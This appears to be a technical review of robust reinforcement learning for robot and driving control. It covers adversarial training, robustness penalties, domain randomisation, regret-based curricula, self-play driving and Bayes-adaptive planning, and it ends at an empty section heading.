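*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) replaces RARL's single adversary with a group and trains only the few most harmful ones in each round. The paper reports that when every adversary in the group kept learning, the finished policy did badly against the worst of them, even though it had trained against that group.

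### An opponent that takes over the controls

A designer who uses RARL still has to decide where forces may act. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) reduced this choice to one number, α, by letting the adversary interfere with the policy's own actions. In the probabilistic version, the machine carries out the adversary's action instead of the policy's with probability α, which resembles a sudden shove. In the noisy version, the machine always carries out (1 − α) times the policy's action plus α times the adversary's, which is closer to a constant force, such as extra weight.

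The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. Each model in the set mixes the nominal transition probabilities, with weight 1 − α, and those of some other action, with weight α. If α = 0.2, the robot's crossing of the dry floor is a single decision, and the most harmful action always makes it fall, the fast gait is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The total-variation set of radius 0.2 gave a slightly lower value, 7, because there the adversary could turn safe crossings into falls with all of its 0.2, whereas here some of the crossings it replaces would have ended in a fall anyway. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also describes the two kinds of set as closely related.

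Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience limits the set to changes that some action of the robot could produce. If no motor command on a dry floor has the same effect as foam, the set does not include foam at any value of α.

For finite tables, Tessler and colleagues proved that their algorithm for the probabilistic version converges to the best robust value. They had no such proof for neural networks and called their neural-network algorithm a heuristic. The best policy for the noisy version may have to choose actions at random, but the networks they trained always give the same action in the same state. Both versions still beat the baseline on most simulated tasks, even without disturbances. On the pole-balancing task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because an adversary with a tenth of the control was too strong for that task. Tessler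 and colleagues had tuned α on the hopper and used the same value for every task.

### An opponent that alters what the policy sees

A faulty sensor gives the policy a wrong reading without directly changing the forces on the robot or its commands. A car whose satellite positioning is two metres off, for example, may steer into a wall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial MDP for this case. The true state s evolves as usual, but the policy sees a reading ŝ that an adversary picks from a set B(s) of readings close to s.

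For a fixed policy, a Bellman equation with a minimum over readings gives the worst-case value. Finding the best policy is much harder than in a robust MDP. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which a randomising policy beats every deterministic one and no policy is best from all starting states. The adversary can make different states look alike, so an action that helps in one of them may do harm in another.

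Zhang and colleagues found that altering the readings during training, as engineers do for image classifiers, badly hurt performance on the simulated humanoid. They used PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies. An ordinary policy earned a reward of about 5,270 with correct readings and 880 under the strongest disturbance. A policy trained with altered readings at half of its steps earned 234 and 98 respectively.

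They had more success with a penalty on sensitivity, based on a bound on how much a policy can lose:

largest loss ≤ C × largest distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ)

The distance is the total variation between the policy's action probabilities for the true state and for the altered reading, and C is a constant. A policy that acts almost the same for similar readings gives the adversary little to exploit. At each visited state, the algorithm therefore looks for the allowed reading that changes the policy's action most and adds the size of that change to the training loss. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, the size of the change is the squared shift in the mean action divided by the variance. With the better of two ways of computing this penalty, the humanoid scored about 6,620 with correct readings and 6,070 under the strongest disturbance tested.

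The bound is a reason to use the penalty, but it is far too loose to certify a robot. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the original constant and replaced it with 2 / (1 − γ)² times the largest reward. Their version also uses the average distance instead of the largest. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the new constant is 20,000, although no policy can earn or lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the two sets of action probabilities overlap by more than 99.5% on average.

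### Choosing the wider bridge

A policy can respond smoothly to its sensors and still plan poorly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A penalty on sensitivity does not steer the robot to the wide bridge in fog, because the decision depends on what happens many steps later.

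*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, addressed this weakness. When the policy is fixed, the policy and the simulator together form an ordinary MDP for the adversary, whose action is the altered reading and whose reward is the negative of the policy's. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary to plan ahead. The paper's method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), alternates between training the policy and training the adversary, as RARL does.

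Unlike in RARL, the policy doesn't see the true state. A reading may be false, but the policy can detect this if the reading doesn't fit with the sequence of other readings and actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the policy a memory, using a recurrent network (an LSTM). For two of their four tasks, the table shows the average return with correct readings and the lowest average return across six kinds of disturbance.

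| Training method | Ant, correct readings | Ant, worst disturbance | Hopper, correct readings | Hopper, worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 | 3,167 | 636 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,705 | 1,076 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 3,487 | 1,224 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 3,291 | 1,772 |

The negative figure means that the adversary made the four-legged "ant" walk backwards. On this robot, whose state has 111 numbers, the penalty helped more than training against a learned adversary, while on the simpler hopper the adversary helped slightly more. Combining them worked best on all four tasks, which fits the idea that oversensitive networks and bad plans are separate weaknesses. A stronger penalty could not replace the adversary. On the hopper, the strongest penalty reduced the return with correct readings to about 1,440,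 and no penalty setting matched ATLA's worst-case return.

ATLA roughly doubles the amount of simulation because the policy and the adversary each need their own episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues describe two extensions from 2022. Sun and colleagues split the adversary's task into two simpler parts so that the method could handle camera images. Liang and colleagues introduced WocaR-RL, which estimates the policy's worst-case value directly and needs no episodes with an adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues themselves proved that, in a softened version of the game, the adversary's value is the negative of the policy's value. Their algorithm can therefore compute the adversary from the policy's own value estimates, without extra episodes. Unlike ATLA, it can also learn from stored experience.

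### When a penalty equals a worst case

Penalties may look like a rough substitute for worst-case planning, but in some cases the two are exactly the same. The simplest case is one decision between two actions with uncertain rewards. The policy picks the actions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, and the designer estimates their rewards as r₁ and r₂. The true rewards are r₁ + δ₁ and r₂ + δ₂, and the designer knows only that the error lies in a ball of size e:

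√(δ₁² + δ₂²) ≤ e

The policy's expected reward is π₁r₁ + π₂r₂, plus the effect of the error, π₁δ₁ + π₂δ₂. This last sum is lowest when the error points in exactly the opposite direction to the policy, with each δ proportional to −π. It then equals −e√(π₁² + π₂²), so

worst-case reward = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ − e ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √(π₁² + π₂²)

The minimisation has disappeared, and a penalty of e times the norm of the policy has taken its place. Let the rewards be 9 and 8.5, and let e = 2. A policy that always takes the first action has norm 1, and an even mix has norm 0.707:

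- First action only: 9 − 2 × 1 = 7
- Even mix: 8.75 − 2 × 0.707 ≈ 7.34

The even mix has the lower estimated reward but the better worst case. If the policy always takes one action, the adversary can apply the whole error of 2 to that action's reward. If the policy mixes the two evenly, the adversary has to divide the error between them and can lower each reward by only about 1.41. The best mix takes the first action about 59% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 7.36.

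This advantage depends on the shape of the set. If each reward could be off by 2 regardless of the error in the other, the worst case would be 7 for the first action and 6.5 for the second, and mixing would gain nothing. The s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets differ in the same way, and a coin toss helped there only if the adversary's choices for the two actions were linked.

Derman, Geist and Mannor extended the result to full decision processes in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021). They proved that planning with uncertain rewards is equivalent to planning with a penalty on the policy. If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the penalty also depends on the values of the next states, because a wrong transition costs more when more is at stake. For a transition error in a ball of size e′, the extra term is

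γ e′ ‖π‖ ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the norm of the list of all state values. The Bellman update then has a penalty on the policy and another on the values, but no inner search for the worst model. Their longer version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), presents this as a way to get robustness guarantees from cheaper learning methods.

The equivalence holds for balls around the nominal model that are rectangular by state. The ball of transition errors also has to be small, because otherwise the value penalty can grow from one update to the next and the iteration may not converge. The formula also allows errors whose entries do not sum to zero, so the set includes "models" whose probabilities do not sum to 1. Guarding against these makes the policy more cautious than necessary.

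Many standard algorithms already contain a penalty of this type, since they reward the policy for high entropy (randomness in its actions). Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that such algorithms maximise a lower bound on a worst-case return. Ordinary maximum-entropy training therefore gives some robustness without an adversary. But maximising the bound does not necessarily maximise the worst-case return itself, and for errors in the dynamics the bound requires a modified reward, based on the logarithm of the original one. The designer also doesn't choose the set of disturbances directly, because it depends on the entropy term and the policy, and it may not include a disturbance such as a wet floor.

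### Choosing the weight of the penalty

In the example with two actions, the size of the error determined the weight of the penalty. For neural networks nobody knows the right weight, so researchers usually try several values and keep the best. Andam and colleagues instead ask the designer how much of the return the policy may lose under the worst disturbance. If the tolerance is 20% and the policy earns 5,000, the limit is 1,000. Training then becomes a constrained problem:

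maximise J(π), subject to J(π) − J(π under the worst disturbance) ≤ limit

The standard way to solve such a problem is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which weights the penalty for exceeding the limit. The algorithm raises λ when the estimated loss is above the limit and lowers it when the loss is below. An ordinary penalty is the special case in which λ is fixed.

Computing the true worst-case loss during training would be too slow, so Andam and colleagues derive upper bounds on it for the sensitivity penalty and two other methods, WocaR-RL and Radial. Radial lowers a bound on the training loss for altered readings. For WocaR-RL and Radial, each new bound is the sum of the method's own penalty and the sensitivity penalty. This gives a reason why, in earlier experiments, adding the sensitivity penalty made both methods more robust. The effect can be very large, as on a two-legged walker, where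 WocaR-RL's worst-case result rose from 185 to 4,444.

Andam and colleagues tested each method on three simulated robots, with 2,328 separately trained adversaries per method and robot. The table gives the lowest average return under three families of adversary, with the undisturbed return in brackets.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity penalty, fixed weight | 3,796 (4,903) | 1,129 (3,555) | 401 (6,129) |
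| Sensitivity penalty, learned weight | 4,802 (4,983) | 1,074 (2,276) | 3,866 (5,763) |
| Radial and sensitivity penalty, fixed weights | 4,614 (5,272) | 1,054 (2,877) | 3,977 (4,588) |
| Radial and sensitivity penalty, learned weight | 3,728 (5,903) | 1,487 (2,617) | 4,644 (5,585) |

On every robot, the method with the best worst case has a learned weight, but it is not the same method on all of them, and the learned weight did worse in two of the six comparisons. The results also vary a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of over 1,300 for both learned-weight methods on the walker.

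The tolerance is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but the designer still has to tune it. Of the three values Andam and colleagues tried, 10% was best on the walker, but on HalfCheetah it reduced the worst case of one method to 888. The trained policy may also exceed the limit. With a tolerance of 20%, the hopper's return under the sensitivity penalty fell from 2,276 to 1,074, a loss of 53%. The comparison is not exact, because the limit applies to discounted returns and the test to episode totals. But the algorithm also leaves out some terms of the bound and estimates its constants from recent episodes, which Andam and colleagues acknowledge can break the constraint.

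### Unstable training and missing guarantees

Critics object that learned adversaries can ruin training. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and Tessler and colleagues got worse results when they gave the adversary more updates than the policy. A policy learns nothing from an adversary that always wins, because every action leads to the same failure.

Some researchers have responded by changing the adversary's reward. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a driving policy in a game where the driver's and adversary's rewards were not exact opposites. When a new adversary was trained against each finished policy, this one had no failures, while the RARL policies earned about as little reward as an ordinary one. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the adversary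 maximise the ratio of the controller's cost to the squared size of the disturbance. Doubling the disturbance quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. On a double pendulum, this method had the lowest cost at every force tested, including one above the training range. The benefit was smaller on a single pendulum, which is easier to balance. The ratio comes from H-infinity control, a branch of robust control that limits the effect of the worst possible disturbance, but Lee and Lee do not claim its formal guarantee.

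The lack of a guarantee is the more serious objection. Suppose the robot earns at least 6 against every adversary the engineers have trained. Its worst-case return is the minimum over all allowed disturbances, so it could still be much lower. A learned adversary provides only an upper bound on the worst-case return, but a safety argument requires a lower bound.

Stronger adversaries have repeatedly lowered the published figures. On the walker, the worst-case return of the policy trained with the sensitivity penalty was 3,668 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,908 under ATLA's learned adversary. Andam and colleagues measured 401 with the same limit on the disturbance, but on a policy they had trained themselves. Mathematical bounds on a network's output do provide a certificate, and Zhang and colleagues used them in 2020 to show that some actions could not change under any allowed reading.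 This certificate covers the action at one step but not the return over an episode.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, try to bring learned adversaries closer to the theory. They argue that an adversary that searches through particular disturbances misses the ones in between. Their method, RAPO, uses the dual formula for KL sets, with a network that predicts 1/λ for each state. In the dry-floor example, the best λ is 7.41, which makes a fall count about 3.9 times as much as a safe crossing. RAPO also trains on simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly.

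Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated drone with a load hanging from a cable. In training the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long, and the test doubled both limits and the range of random forces. RAPO's average tracking error was 9.4 cm with no crashes, against 15.2 cm and a crash rate of 25% for RARL. Under training conditions RAPO was almost as accurate as ordinary PPO, at 7.6 against 7.5 cm. Kim and Sreenath base the crash rates on 20 episodes, which seems inconsistent with the 12% and 16% they report for two other methods, because a rate from 20 episodes should be a multiple of 5%. If there were 20 episodes, RAPO's lack of crashes would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

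RAPO also leaves some of the blind spots, because it still relies on KL sets, which exclude anything that cannot happen in the simulators, such as getting stuck on foam. A designer who uses it therefore has to decide which simulated worlds to include.

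## Training across many simulated worlds

Many engineers train walking robots with domain randomisation. They run thousands of copies of the simulator, each with its own friction, mass and motor strength, and train one policy to do well on average over all of them, without a worst-case objective or a learned adversary. Supporters argue that this breadth of experience, rather than training for the worst case, has made it possible to use learned controllers on real robots. For example, in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk, goose-step, run, jump and climb stairs, then ran the policies on the physical robot with no further training.

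The method changes only the simulator's settings, so it works with any learning algorithm. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* traces it to a 1995 experiment that added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during learning. Newer versions change the simulator's physical parameters.

### An average in place of a minimum

Let ξ stand for the context, such as the type of floor, and let ν be the distribution from which the designer draws it. Domain randomisation looks for

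max over π of E[ J(π, P_ξ) ], with ξ drawn from ν

This formula takes an average where worst-case planning takes a minimum. If 80% of the training floors are dry and the rest are wet, the fast gait averages 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 and the careful gait averages 6, so training favours the fast gait, as it would whenever more than a quarter of the floors were dry. A worst-case planner picks the careful gait no matter how rare wet floors are.

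The designer therefore has to choose how often each value is drawn, as well as the range. Most designers draw each parameter uniformly between two limits. The table compares the limits that Wu and colleagues used for walking with those in *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which trained a humanoid with extra limbs.

| Parameter | Wu and colleagues | *Humanoid SRL* |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | Coefficient of 0.2 to 1.5 | 50% to 100% of nominal |
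| Mass | 2 kg less to 5 kg more on the trunk | 90% to 110% of nominal |
| Motor strength | 70% to 100% | 95% to 105% |
| Delay of commands | 5 to 10 time steps | 0 to 20 milliseconds |

If the time steps in the first column are those of the simulated motor controller, which runs 200 times a second, the delay is 25 to 50 milliseconds, and the two projects' delay ranges do not overlap. Robots differ, but designers also make different guesses, and there is no standard way to set the limits.

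With the ranges fixed, Wu and colleagues' training loop runs as follows:

1. Each of 4,096 simulated robots draws its own parameters for the episode.
2. All of them run the current policy. It receives joint angles, speeds and tilt from the last 21 time steps, but not the friction or the masses. Every 10 seconds the simulator gives each robot a random shove.
3. A second network, the critic, predicts each robot's return. The critic does receive the friction and the force of the shoves, because the engineers need it only in simulation. The learning algorithm, PPO, makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than the critic predicted. Each update pools the data from all the robots, so the policy improves on average over the worlds.
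4. Robots that fall or finish their episode start again with new parameters, and the loop repeats up to 40,000 times.

Training across many simulated worlds takes little time on current hardware. *MorFiC* (2026) trained policies for four-legged robots on 400 million time steps, at least 23 days of simulated walking, in about two hours on a laptop. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Their simulations included random masses, friction and delays, rough ground and frequent shoves. The choice of algorithm still mattered, since PPO struggled when the shoves came every one to three seconds and their own algorithms did not.

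The humanoid results show that averaging can be enough, but they do not compare it with worst-case training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the randomisation itself matters. Its policies trained in a simple simulator and then drove in CARLA, a more detailed one. During training, the simulator multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without these factors steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

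### When training on an average transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, ask how much worse a policy trained this way can perform on the real system than the best policy for that system. They model the simulator as a set of M decision processes, or worlds, and assume one of them matches reality. Each episode takes place in a randomly drawn world, and the policy does not observe which one. The policy's gap in a world is the return of the best policy for that world minus the policy's own return there.

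Suppose some policy has a gap of at most C in every world. The randomised policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average gap is also at most C. With M equally likely worlds, its gaps add up to at most M × C, and since no gap is negative, its gap in the real world cannot exceed that total. With five worlds and C = 2, the randomised policy's gap in the real world could be as large as 10, but only if its gap in each of the other four worlds were zero.

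To complete the proof, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that needs memory and has a small gap in every world. If the worlds are clearly different, the policy first tries actions whose results differ between them, rules out the worlds that do not fit, and then does what is best in the one that remains. The loss from this trial phase grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in an episode. If the worlds may be almost identical, a similar construction gives a gap that grows with √H, and no policy can improve on that rate in general. The loss per step still shrinks as episodes get longer, halving when the length quadruples.

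A policy without memory cannot tell the worlds apart in this way, and its loss per step may never shrink. In the floor example, a robot that recognised the floor at once would walk fast on dry floors and carefully on wet ones, averaging 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, while the best policy that ignores the floor averages 8.2. The benefit is larger when the floors are evenly mixed, where the averages are 7.5 and 7. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) reports robot experiments in which policies with memory coped with more variation in training and did better on the real machine.

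Real simulators draw worlds from continuous ranges, which contain infinitely many worlds. The factor M then becomes one divided by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. The bound also requires that worlds close together give the policy similar returns. If one draw in a hundred is close to the real world, the bound is about 100 × C. A wider range is more likely to include the real system but reduces the share of training spent near it.

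The theorems also require that the robot can get from any state to any other in bounded expected time. A robot that breaks while testing the floor violates this condition, and the gap can then be as large as the whole return.

### Widening the range during training

Wide ranges can make a task too hard early in training, because a robot that falls immediately in most worlds learns little. Many projects therefore use a curriculum, which starts with easy worlds and adds harder ones. Wu and colleagues raise the minimum delay from two time steps to five on a schedule. Other curricula respond to the policy's progress. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) trains a network to predict how hard each path across rough ground is for the current policy, and uses the predictions to choose the next paths. This raised the success rate by 56.3%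 over training without a curriculum.

A designer can also apply a curriculum to the robustness radius of a worst-case method. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, do this for KL sets. Their algorithm starts with a small radius ρ and updates it by

new ρ = ρ + κ [ 2α (ρ_target − ρ) − γ / (1 − γ) × average λ ]

where κ is a step size and α sets the pace. The first term moves the radius towards the target. In the second, λ is the price on distance from the dual formula for KL sets, and it measures how much a slightly larger radius would cost the current policy. In the dry-floor example λ is 7.41, so raising the radius by 0.01 lowers the fast gait's worst-case value by about 0.07. While the policy is fragile, λ is high and holds the radius back. As the policy becomes less sensitive to the model, λ falls and the radius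 can grow.

Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% in return under disturbances. The table gives some of their results for PPO on two simulated robots, with every physical parameter off by up to 10% or 50%.

| Radius during training | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 50% | Walker2d, 10% | Walker2d, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary PPO) | 1,468 | 386 | 1,625 | 611 |
| Large and fixed | 1,517 | 478 | 477 | 293 |
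| Raised in a straight line | 1,167 | 134 | 896 | 512 |
| Drawn at random | 1,717 | 448 | 642 | 368 |
| Self-paced | 2,339 | 935 | 2,015 | 636 |

On the walker, a large fixed radius gave a worse policy than no robustness at all, even with the physics off by 50%. This fits the supporters' complaint that pessimism from the start hinders learning. But all these returns are low compared with the sensor experiments of Andam and colleagues, where ordinary and robust policies for the same robots reached around 5,000, so some of the advantage may come from faster early learning. The update rule also stops increasing the radius when the two terms cancel. Unless λ has fallen to zero, this happens below the target, so the finished policy may have trained for a smaller set than the designer specified.

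### Looking for worlds with high regret

Sampling worlds uniformly gives as much training time to worlds the policy has mastered as to worlds it could still learn from. An adversary that picks the worlds with the lowest return tends to pick impossible ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed choosing worlds by regret, the gap between the policy's return in a world and the return of the best policy for that world.

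On a dry floor the best gait earns 9, so the fast gait has a regret of 0 and the careful gait 3. On a wet floor the best gait earns 6, so the fast gait has a regret of 1 and the careful gait 0. A designer who wants the smallest worst-case regret therefore picks the fast gait, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 3 for the careful gait. A designer who wants the highest worst-case return would instead pick the careful gait, which earns at least 6, compared with 5 for the fast gait.

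If we add a flooded room in which every policy earns 0, both gaits have a worst-case return of 0, so worst-case return no longer distinguishes them. An adversary that minimises return would send the robot to the flooded room every time. Regret in that room is 0 because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximises regret would instead choose environments where the robot can improve.

The best possible return in a complicated world is unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second policy. Their method, PAIRED, trains a network that designs worlds and two policies that act in them, the protagonist and the antagonist. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. The designer and the antagonist are trained to raise this number, and the protagonist is trained to lower it. The designer gets no reward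 for an impossible world, where both policies fail, or for a world that both have mastered. As the protagonist improves, the worlds have to become harder. In maze experiments, the protagonists solved new, hand-made mazes more often than policies trained on random or worst-case mazes.

Later methods drop the network that designs the worlds. Prioritised Level Replay draws worlds at random, stores those with high estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored worlds, such as moving an obstacle.

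### Where regret-based design fails

Estimates of regret can be poor. A common estimate is the highest return the policy has achieved in a world minus its current expected return there. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested such estimates on 2,500 simulated navigation tasks for a wheeled robot. The common estimate correlated slightly with the policy's success rate and not at all with how much the policy could still learn, so much of the training time went to tasks the robot had already mastered. With several robots in the same space, the leading regret-based methods did no better than plain domain randomisation.

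Rutherford and colleagues found that true regret worked well where they could compute it, so they blame the estimates of regret rather than the use of regret itself. They instead score each world p(1 − p), where p is the policy's probability of success in that world. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for worlds that the policy always or never solves. The method regularly tries the policy on thousands of random worlds and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It draws half of its training worlds from these and generates the other half at random. It beat the regret-based methods and plain randomisation in four test domains, including on each policy's own worst worlds. A world that is solvable but still too hard for the policy also scores zero, so the policy meets such worlds only in the random half.

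Training on the worlds with the highest regret can stop the learning too early, even when regret is computed exactly. Suppose the robot cannot tell wet floors from dry ones and may choose its gait at random. It minimises its worst-case regret, at 0.75, by walking fast three times out of four. The adversary's best strategy is to make three quarters of the floors wet, although only a fifth of real floors are. Neither side can then improve. If the robot could still remove a regret of 0.5 on staircases, it would not learn to, because the adversary would keep choosing floors with a regret of 0.75.

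Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. They demonstrate it by mixing T-shaped mazes, in which the agent has to guess where the goal is, with ordinary mazes that it could learn to solve. Their remedy fixes the policy's behaviour in the worlds with the highest regret, then repeats the game on the remaining worlds. They describe the algorithm as a proof of concept.

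### Self-play driving

The largest demonstration of broad training comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a study from Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated city. They used neither regret nor a worst-case objective. In this kind of self-play, the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

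Each world contains up to 150 road users, placed at random on one of eight maps that the simulator stretches, shears and flips. The road users vary in size and turning ability, and the simulator adds noise to their movements. It also gives each driver a different reward, so some put avoiding collisions above everything else while others run red lights. Each driver observes its own reward weights but not those of the others. The drivers are trained using PPO with the usual objective of maximising average return. The algorithm discards up to 80% of the data, removing uneventful moments whose outcome the critic had already predicted.

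Training took less than ten days on eight graphics processors and covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, at a stated cost of under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, without training on any of them or on any human driving. In the benchmark built on Waymo data, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided five of them. In a long simulated test, it drove 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. Conditions in that test were gentler than in training, with less noise, cautious settings for every driver and only copies of the same policy on the road.

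Scale alone does not seem to explain the Apple policy's success. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies by self-play for 100 billion steps, a tenth as many as the Apple policy, with the same reward for every driver. More training did not close the gap between how well a policy drove among copies of itself and how well it drove among rule-based cars. The paper credits the Apple policy's success to its varied rewards, which supports the case for breadth. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can also produce driving conventions that work among copies but are incompatible with people.

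Sisask and colleagues followed the Apple recipe on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with smaller networks and at most 630 years of simulated driving. Their cars scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's test routes, against 93 for the original. Some of the failures came from the simulator's rules. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane approaching it, and some cars learned to avoid the penalty by going around the line in the oncoming lane. Every training world had this flaw, so training on more of them would not have corrected it.

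### What an average can hide

The main objection to domain randomisation is that a policy can do well on average and still fail completely in some of the worlds. Dennis and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing about any particular difficult combination of parameters, and the bound of Chen and colleagues allows the whole loss to fall on a single world. The fast gait averages 8.2 even though the robot falls half the time on wet floors.

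Failures that occur only when several conditions shift together are especially easy to miss. Suppose a robot fails only when friction, motor strength, payload and delay are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. With independent draws, this happens in one world out of 10,000, so of 4,096 simulated robots, fewer than one on average is in such a world at any time. If the policy scores 0 there and 8 everywhere else, its average is 7.9992, and fixing the failure would barely raise it. In use, the four conditions may not be independent. For example, a robot carrying a heavy pack through the rain on a low battery faces high payload, low friction and weak motors at the same time.

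A designer who suspects that a particular combination of conditions is difficult can sample it more often, and can otherwise search for difficult combinations. Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 solvable worlds, find the small percentage in which the policy does worst, and test it there again. Both methods work only for conditions that the simulator can produce. *TransCurriculum* (2026) widened its ranges of speeds, physical parameters and terrain together, which cut the performance loss between simulator and robot from 27% to 18%. Its four-legged robot still slipped on pebbles and broken rock because the simulator had no loose ground.

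## Identifying the system during use and adapting to it

A robot that uses the same gait on every floor ignores what it could learn from its first few steps. Supporters of adaptation consider this wasteful because the hidden context usually stays the same for a while and affects how the robot moves. Suppose the robot can begin each crossing with a test step that lowers its return by 0.1 and reveals whether the floor is dry or wet. It then walks fast on a dry floor, for a return of 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, and carefully on a wet one, for a return of 6 − 0.1 = 5.9.

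| Strategy | Dry | Wet | Average if a fifth of floors are wet | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 9 | 5 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Careful gait | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Test step, then choose | 8.9 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 0.1 |

The test step gives the best average and the lowest regret, and its worst case is only 0.1 below the careful gait's. If the test step lowered the return by more than 0.2, the fast gait would have the better average.

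### Planning with a belief about the model

The Bayes-adaptive MDP is the standard way to work out when such a test is worth its price. The robot keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible model, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. The policy then acts on the physical state and the belief together, a pair that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) calls the hyper-state. In the form that Murphy gives, the Bellman equation becomes

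V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, b, a) is the average of the models' transition probabilities, weighted by the belief, and b′ is the belief after the robot sees s′. Since the value of the next step depends on b′, an action can be worth taking for the information it provides.

Suppose the robot has no test step, has to cross the same floor twice, and assigns a probability of 0.75 to the floor being wet. Both gaits earn 6 on average for a single crossing. With the careful gait, the robot never falls on a wet or dry floor, so it learns nothing and earns 12 over two crossings. With the fast gait, it stays upright 60% of the time. If it stays upright, the probability of a wet floor drops to 0.625, and a second fast crossing earns 6.5 on average. If it falls, the probability rises to 0.94, and it should make the second crossing carefully, for 6. Starting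 with the fast gait therefore earns 6 + 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 12.3 on average, and the extra 0.3 is the value of what the robot learns from the first crossing.

Nobody can solve this equation exactly for a realistic robot. According to *EUBRL* (2025), this is because there can be too many combinations of state and belief to list, and because the planner has to recalculate the belief at every new state. With two kinds of floor, the belief is a single number. But if a robot has 5 actions with 10 possible outcomes each, there are about 10¹⁷ possible histories after ten steps, and each may lead to a different belief.

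A common shortcut, the mean MDP, holds the belief fixed while planning and updates it only between plans. In the example, this method would rate the two gaits equally for the first crossing, without counting the 0.3. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that instead searches simulated futures and saves time by not updating the belief within each simulation. Its plans approach the best possible policy as the number of simulations grows.

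### Why a few training worlds leave the context hidden

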